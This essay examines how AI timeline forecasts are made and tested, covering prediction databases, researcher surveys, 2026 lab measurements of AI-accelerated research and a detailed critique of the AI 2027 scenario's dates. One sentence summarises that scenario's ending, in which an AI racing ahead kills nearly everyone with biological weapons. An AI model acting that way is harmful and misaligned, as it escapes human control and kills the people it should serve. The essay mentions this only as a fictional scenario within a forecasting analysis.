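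Some older arguments that human-level AI is impossible also look weaker when reduced to testable predictions. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine could never match a human mind, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reply that Lucas assumed a running program is more like a perfect logical system than like a person. People cope with being inconsistent, and a program might too. The argument's only testable prediction is that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They apply similar reasoning to a theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The theorem does not rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

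### A label that excludes very little

If a computer can match the brain, physics probably allows it to do much more. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information takes at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts. On Kurzweil's estimate that it performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, each one uses 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, which is about 700,000 times the minimum for a bit. Even if every calculation erased a hundred bits, a computer at Landauer's limit could do some 7,000 times as much calculation as the brain for the same power. No existing chip comes close, and more calculation does not guarantee better thinking, but the brain is clearly not near the limit that physics sets.

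One person can claim that AI will draft most business letters, another that it will run companies without human staff, and a third that it will do a century's worth of scientific research in a year. All three claims are compatible with the known laws of physics, so Kaku's Class I would include them all, and Clarke's principle that people will achieve whatever is possible would apply equally to each. Yet the last claim is far more extreme than the first, and many researchers doubt that it is technically feasible because experiments take time and laboratories have to be built.

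A scheme based on physics can rank perpetual motion machines and warp drives below an assembler because they face objections from physics, but it can't rank claims about AI this way. To separate modest AI claims from extreme ones, a reader has to ask what the system would do, how anyone would build it, and by when.

### Ninety-five dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied predictions about timing. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from literature published since 1950, and sorted predictions into four types.

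| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A program will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If human-level AI is cheap and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating it will produce AI |
| Issues and metastatements | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of knowledge |

Only the first type has to include a date. A plan is a claim about technical feasibility, and many "issues" are claims that something is impossible or harder than it looks. Sorting predictions this way at least keeps a reader from mistaking a plan for a forecast.

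The database contained 95 timeline predictions, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date, and the same ambiguity makes Vinge's 1993 prediction hard to grade. The resulting dates often differed by fifty years.

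Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI gets that practice. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from a lot of work and money and is easier to predict. Managers can estimate how long it takes to make a video game, even though the work is creative, because they have seen many others made. But nobody could say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because a proof requires insight. Forecasters who say that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's power assume that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often gave no argument for this.

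Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was wrong. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and several others therefore appeared in both groups, because they were counted as experts only when they gave no reasons for a prediction. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. By then the 2014 follow-up had repeated the mistaken result.

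Armstrong then compared groups based on people's actual occupations.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show that researchers on general AI knew more. Their optimism may have come before their expertise, because people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to spend their careers trying to build it.

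The cluster around twenty years survives the correction, except among "everyone else". Critics often mention it as a sign of bad faith, since twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important and late enough to avoid embarrassment. There is a more innocent explanation. If AI had the same chance h of arriving every year, the date with a 50% chance would always lie

$$\frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

years ahead. With h at about 3.5%, this is twenty years, and it stays twenty years however long people wait. A forecaster could therefore say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 1990 without contradiction. But on those assumptions there was an 87.5% chance that AI would arrive within sixty years, so a long run of failures should eventually lower anyone's estimate of h.

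### Predicting rescue at seventy

Drexler's critics suspected that forecasters expect life-saving technology to arrive just in time to save their own lives. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made this charge more precisely in a 1993 talk titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, according to Kevin Kelly's post *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched for every predictor.

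Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Some fourteen years later, Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, but to get that figure he had to assume that people would live to a hundred. That result is much weaker than a match at seventy. Kelly still proposed a general law that most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope.

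Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected end of the predictor's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on the same database. If people dated AI to the end of their own lives, older people would expect it much sooner than younger ones. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, and the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that one quantity accounts for:

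$$(-0.017)^2 \approx 0.0003.$$

Age therefore accounted for about 0.03% of the variation.

These tests count against the law for human-level AI, but Maes was talking about uploading. People who fear death have a reason to hope that uploading arrives before they die. Human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, so there is less reason to expect wishful thinking about its date. AI Impacts therefore leaves open whether the law holds for technologies that could prevent death. Nobody has repeated Maes's own comparison using data that others can check.

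### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Armstrong and Sotala had to use whatever predictions people had published. A survey can ask many researchers the same question, and AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has run several. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

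One survey used two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
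| All tasks: year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks: year with a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations: year with a 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations: year with a 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The surveyed researchers' combined answers put full automation of jobs 69 years later than machines being able to do every task. Yet an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and full automation should be at least as likely by any given year. Grace and her colleagues could not explain the gap. The question about jobs came after questions about surgeons, truck drivers and other specific workers, which may have reminded people of obstacles. Some may also have imagined robots and adoption despite the instructions.

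Another change of wording doubled the median estimate of how long human-level AI would take. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their combined median was 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median was 34 years away. Grace and her colleagues did not know which set of answers was more accurate and gave them equal weight.

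The arithmetic affects the headline year as well. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that someone has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher gives AI a 50% chance within 10 years and another gives it 50% within 100, and each assumes a constant yearly chance. The average of their two medians is 55 years. If one instead averages their probabilities for each year, as Grace and her colleagues did, the combined chance reaches 50% when

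$$2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/100} = 1,$$

which happens after about 26 years. Both are reasonable summaries of the same two opinions.

The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), contains a third estimate, based on how far researchers said their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years. Hanson's estimate for nanotechnology used the same method and had the same weakness.

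AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as a human. A footnote to the same post sets a higher standard, describing AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

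The headline was a median date of 2050. However, the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert thought this only 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%,$$

so the year with an even chance, without the assumption, is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The question also asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Panellists therefore had to predict how their colleagues would apply a label as well as what machines would do.

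The same experts expected large effects much earlier. They rated AI on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average they gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or higher by 2040. The calculation above puts their estimate for AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Evidently they think AI can transform society without first meeting the definition of AGI, so a date for AGI may be of little use in predicting when the effects will come.

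### A forecast for 2050, tested in 2026

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. In one of them, an AI system would receive a list of famous open questions in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium problems. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this task within 27 years, or by 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks.

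On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem allows such a force.

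The phrase "without more input from humans" is harder to apply. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a strict grader might say the agents had human help beyond the published literature. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. AI did much of the work, but the two mathematicians took part, so the proof would not meet the survey's wording.

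A later result is easier to grade. On December 2, Anthropic posted a proof that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). This was not one of the Millennium problems, but the survey gave those only as examples. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala used as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, also came in November 2026 with the help of AI.

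So the task took about three years and not 27. It may even have taken less, because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. How badly this reflects on the forecast depends on the probability it gave to an early success. If the yearly chance were constant and the median 27 years, the chance within three years would be

$$1 - 2^{-3/27} \approx 7\%.$$

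Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. One such event also can't discredit the other 38 forecasts. The survey's 17-year forecast for a machine to wire a new house may still prove right or too short.

But other forecasts from the period erred in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored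 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, although leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

This reverses the usual pattern among the futurists, whose dates for most technologies were too early. But when Epoch AI examined forecasts about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the reversal doesn't show that the people with the shortest timelines are right about human-level AI. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what a system with those scores will be able to do.

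The results in mathematics also make "human-level" harder to apply. Very few people could solve a Millennium problem, so by that measure AI far surpasses most humans. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which occupations machines would automate last, the most common category of answers was "Computer and Mathematical". Yet a system that does the work of even one office profession poorly can still fail the 2026 panel's definition of AGI, which requires excellent performance in all of them.

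### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Because people already improve AI and AI can match what people do, this is almost certainly physically possible. The disagreement is about whether it has begun.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. The 2023 survey asked how likely it is to be broadly correct that, if machines did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance", the same as in 2016 and 2022. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement is possible but not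 on when it would come, and the academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress.

By then several companies were measuring their own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users.

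In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

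The two reports sound contradictory, but both could be accurate. Suppose that tasks of the kind OpenAI counted make up a share w of all research work, that agents complete a share c of them instantly, and that failed attempts cost nothing. Research then goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{1-wc}.$$

If such tasks made up all of research, raising c from 23% to 46% would raise S from 1.3 to 1.85. But research also includes deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and judging the results. If the tasks took up only a quarter of research time, the same increase in c would raise S from 1.06 to 1.13, a change too small for most capability indexes to detect.

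AI may have contributed even if the index is steady, because progress might have slowed without it if the easier ideas had run out. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how fast the company would have advanced with the same computers and staff but no AI help, and nobody has run that experiment for a whole company.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has estimated the overall pace at another company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's view that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If one applies that share to the exponent, the speed-up due to AI is

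$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7,$$

and the range runs from about 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and his co-authors concluded that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in their scenario *AI 2027*, and all of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The low end of the range would be fairly close to what Google DeepMind reported about itself, while the high end would mean that two years of progress take ten months.

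| What someone measured | Result | Has recursive self-improvement begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that agents finish alone (OpenAI) | 46%, up from 23% | Yes, if helping with research is enough |
| Code changes that need a human (Google DeepMind) | About 88% | No, if AI must work without people |
| Rise of a capability index (Google DeepMind) | Steady | No, if progress must speed up |
| Pace compared with the past (METR, on Anthropic) | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Probably, if any speed-up due to AI is enough |

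None of these figures measures whether the process feeds on itself, which is what the word "recursive" suggests. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a time T to build, and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it. All later generations together would take no longer than

$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}.$$

If T is six months and q is 0.9, the series sums to five years. In practice the intervals would stop shrinking well before then, since companies can't train a model in an hour or build a chip factory in a day. If q is 1, a new generation will keep arriving every six months indefinitely, even if AI does nearly all the work on each one. The share of tasks AI completes today could be the same in both cases.

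Forecasters face a similar choice of measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) had based their dates for fully automated coding on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete reliably. They came to prefer a measure of how much faster engineers work with AI, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation, or whether any would. There was already enough disagreement about what such measurements imply that METR (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, to find out where they disagreed.

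Google DeepMind's account changed within weeks. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have seen new evidence since October, or he may have meant only that AI was helping to build its successors, which the October report had also described. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" fits either reading, but the two imply very different rates of progress in 2027.

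## AI 2027: technologies moved from "science fiction" to "exists" on a calendar

If AI systems learn to do AI research, they may soon do other kinds of research too, so a forecaster who can date the first step can try to date the inventions that follow. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *AI 2027*, a story written for the AI Futures Project, a new American nonprofit. The story follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until December 2027, when its AI becomes much better than the best human at every mental task. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control of AI. In the other, it races on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

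### The three labels

A panel beside the AI 2027 story sorted technologies by how close they were to existing at each point in the plot. John Clark described it to the online group Extropolis two days after publication. Clark (2025), in *The A.I. Futures Project*, gives the labels as "currently existing, emerging tech, and science fiction". In the scenario, all but one of the technologies that started as science fiction exist by the end of 2035, most of them before 2029.

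| Technology | Date it becomes "existing" |
|---|---|
| AI better than the best human at everything that doesn't require a body | November 2027 |
| Useful humanoid robots | June 2028 |
| Uploading | October to December 2028 |
| A cure for cancer | December 2028 |
| A fully self-sufficient robot economy | December 2028 |
| Mirror life | December 2030 or December 2035 |
| Nanobots that copy themselves | December 2035 |
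| Dyson spheres | Still "emerging" in 2035 |

Mirror life would be organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists fear it because immune systems might not recognise it. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of structures that surrounds a star and captures much of its light.

Mirror life has two dates because Clark gave December 2035 in April and December 2030 in June, without explaining the change. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025) also dated the middle label, "emerging technology". Mirror life would reach it in January 2027 and uploading in April 2028, only six months before uploading would exist.

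AI 2027 gives no test for moving a technology from one label to the next, and its events suggest several. In the ending where the company races on, new medicines arrive every week in 2028 but move slowly through the American drug regulator, and the story mentions cures for most diseases only in late 2029. A cure for cancer therefore seems to "exist" once an AI has found it, perhaps well before patients can get it. The robot economy's label is harder to explain, because Clark's list makes that economy fully self-sufficient by December 2028, when the story's robot factories still depend on trade with the human economy.

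Uploading is even vaguer. In 2030 the story's robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies "for future study or revival". A stored scan might count as an upload, or the term may apply only to a mind running on a computer. NASA's readiness levels avoid this problem by naming the evidence each level requires.

AI 2027 also uses "science fiction" in a weaker sense than most people do, to mean only that nobody has the technology yet. The label doesn't imply any doubt about physics, since humanoid robots and mirror life break no known law. Dating each label to a month does give the scheme one advantage over the Orion's Arm grades, which go out of date without warning.

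### How one date moves the others

The story's main milestones all fall in 2027. In March, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which does the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In August, it has a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the mental work in AI research. Superintelligence arrives in December.

The AI Futures Project based its date for the first milestone mainly on METR's time horizon for coding tasks, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could do software tasks that take a skilled person years.

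For each later milestone, the forecasters first estimated how long people would need to reach it by improving software without AI help. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work. If H is the time people would need alone and m is the average speed-up, the step takes

$$t = \frac{H}{m}.$$

In the AI 2027 scenario, the speed-up, m, is 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it averages about 10 over those five months, the forecasters are in effect assuming that people alone would need about 50 months (H), or roughly four years, to get from automated coding to automated research. If the speed-up stayed at 4, the same step would take a little over a year and end in the spring of 2028.

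This speed-up applies only to finding better methods, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace because factories still have to make the chips. A tenfold speed-up in methods therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

The next table shows what happens if the superhuman coder arrives a year late. The middle column keeps every later gap between milestones the same. The last column also doubles each of those gaps, as might happen if AI helped with research only half as much as expected.

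| | In the scenario | Coder a year late | Coder a year late, later gaps doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | December 2028 | September 2029 |
| Uploading | October 2028 | October 2029 | May 2031 |
| Mirror life (Clark's June date) | December 2030 | December 2031 | September 2035 |

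If the superhuman coder arrives a year late, every later technology also arrives a year late, but slower progress after that delays the last technologies most. The forecasters thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. If it went five times slower and stayed that slow, mind uploading would arrive in 2035 even if the coder arrived on time.

The AI Futures Project runs a role-playing exercise on the scenario. Its *About Us* describes the exercise and calls April 2027 the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Every date Clark lists for a technology to exist is later.

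The chain also leaves out how hard each technology is to build. Epoch AI points out that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. Forecasters have thought a lot about how good AI might become but rarely work out what a Dyson sphere or a nanobot would require.

Uploading shows why this matters. The fruit fly brain that researchers have mapped has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or some 600,000 times as many, and

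$$\log_2 600{,}000 \approx 19.$$

If superintelligence arrived in December 2027 and had to scan a human brain using the same method by October 2028, scanning capacity would have to double about every sixteen days. The superintelligence might find a much better method, but the date would then depend on one that nobody can describe, much as Orion's Arm relies on minds that know how to build wormholes.

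### Why the story is set in 2027

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for arrival, but readers often took it for their best guess. The most likely year can be earlier than the median, the year by which arrival has an even chance. For example, a forecaster might give a technology a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and less than 20% in any later year. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2028, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 35%.

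Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median forecast of 2027 when the writing began. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, reports that his median had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and partly to avoid rewriting the story. Another author, Eli Lifland, had a median forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder.

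Lifland defended the scenario's level of detail in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said vague claims are more likely to be true, but working through a specific story is useful even if that story is unlikely. This is a fair defence of the plot, where readers can see that one event leads to another. It works less well for the panel, where "October 2028" looks like a forecast but has no probability attached.

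### The dispute over the timeline model

The best-known critique of the model behind the first date is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It examines the model's assumptions and its code, which was only about 300 lines long. The model's authors were helpful when titotal wrote to them, and Lifland checked the article for errors before it was published.

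Much of the critique concerns the curve for time horizons. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction q of the previous one, then n doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}.$$

If the first doubling of task length takes four months (T) and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (q), the total time can never exceed 40 months, however many doublings a superhuman coder needs. AI would then be able to complete tasks of unlimited length in a little over three years.

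The model's forecast also barely depends on what AI can do today. If AI can now do one-hour tasks and a superhuman coder must do tasks that take a person ten working years, getting there requires about 14 doublings, which take 31 months in the model. If AI could do only fifteen-second tasks today, it would need eight more doublings, but these would add just five months. With steady four-month doublings, they would add 32 months. A curve that makes today's ability matter so little needs very strong justification.

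Others noticed the same problem. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying out the code before reading the critique and setting the chance of this accelerating growth to roughly zero. It is reasonable to expect some acceleration, since an AI that can work for a month without getting stuck may have most of the skills it needs to work for a year. But this doesn't establish a rate of 10% per doubling.

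Lifland released an updated model in June. titotal thought it was an improvement but said most of the objections still applied. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people see and criticise the reasoning. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good record against past data before anyone based decisions on it, and objected most to people planning their lives around this one. One reader asked which better model people should use.

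*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* sides partly with titotal and partly with Lifland, finding the criticism valuable but arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. The reader who asked for a better model also has a point, because people must plan with some estimate, and an explicit one is easier to correct than a hunch. But the best available model may still not be accurate enough to predict a specific month. The AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on time horizons, which brings it closer to titotal's position on that point.

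### The authors' revisions and grades

The dates moved several times in the next eighteen months.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario: superhuman coder in March 2027 |
| July 2025 | Updated model: median 1.5 years later than before |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo: coding fully automated in 2029, superintelligence about a year later |
| February 2026 | Lifland: coding fully automated in the early 2030s, superintelligence about two years later |
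| Late 2026 | Lifland and his co-authors: AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027 |

In the scenario, uploading follows the superhuman coder by nineteen months, so these revisions would have moved the uploading date from 2028 to 2030 or later and then most of the way back, without any new evidence about brains.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They described progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, as surprisingly slow. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% that August.

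Overall, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over single predictions instead of groups of them gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo trusted those figures less. They converted the pace into dates by stretching the calendar. If s is the number of months from publication to an event in the story and r is the real pace as a fraction of the story's, the event should come after

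$$\frac{s}{r}$$

months. The story's superintelligence comes 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take 49 months, which means May 2029, and at 84% it would take 38 months, which means June 2028. The choice between two ways of averaging the same grades therefore shifts the date by almost a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. After adjusting for this, they expected the step from automated coding to superintelligence to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, whereas in the story it happens within 2027.

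The forecast of how much AI speeds up programmers did badly, partly because the grading measured real progress from a starting figure that was too high. In a comment on the grading, the AI Futures Project noted that the scenario came out before a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, the forecasters thought the speed-up had only just reached the level they had once assumed for early 2025.

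### What had arrived by December 2026

None of the dates in Clark's two posts had passed by December 2026. The earliest is January 2027, when mirror life is due to become an emerging technology. That forecast will be hard to judge without a definition of "emerging". The story's forecasts for 2026 are easier to check.

The story has OpenBrain improving its methods 50% faster with AI's help in early 2026, at least twice as fast by the end of the year and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI was speeding up its overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. If half of progress comes from better methods, those methods were improving at m times their old pace, where

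$$\tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.7,$$

so m is about 2.4, which is close to the story's schedule. The range METR considered plausible runs from about 1.4 to 3.8 on the same assumption, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up at all.

The revenue forecast was also fairly accurate. In the story, the leading company has $35 billion in revenue in 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

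*AI 2027*'s stock market forecast was too high. Its scenario has the market rising 30% in 2026, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, at 24,187 on December 4, only a few per cent above its level at the start of the year. The scenario also has China starting to nationalise its AI research and pool its companies' work in mid-2026, but Chinese companies were still launching rival models that autumn.

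The superhuman coder, due in March 2027, will be a more important test. OpenAI's agents still failed three-quarters of one kind of coding task in October, so a system that can do all the best engineer's coding work five months later would be a large jump.

### Several dates for one technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades, through institutions that people control, and they reject the idea that it will soon become a separate superintelligent agent. A normal technology can still be important in their sense, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

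"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of useful applications and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each moves at its own pace. Factory owners could buy electric power in the 1880s, but it barely raised productivity for about forty years, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In the summer of 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

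On this view, "a cure for cancer exists" needs at least three dates: when an AI finds a promising drug, when trials show that it works and when most patients can get it. The distinction matters for forecasts. Suppose a technology would normally need ten years for invention, five for application and twenty for adoption. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall from 35 years to 26. If AI also made the other two stages five times faster, the total would be six years.

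The two groups disagree about the second calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence alone cannot remove the limits on how fast a technology is applied and adopted. Developers learn how a product fails by letting people use it, and they have to go slowly where failure could kill someone. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

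The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mostly by Alexander. It argues that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adopt them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as limited computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. *AI 2027* disputes the first kind, arguing that better researchers would use the same computers more efficiently.

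AI 2027 deals with the second kind by having governments remove many of the obstacles. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones without the usual regulations, where AI directs human builders through smartphones and smart glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor only if real governments would do the same. A military race gives them a motive, but even without building permits, builders still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. The zones would also do little to speed up the testing of a cancer drug, since doctors need time to see whether patients live longer.

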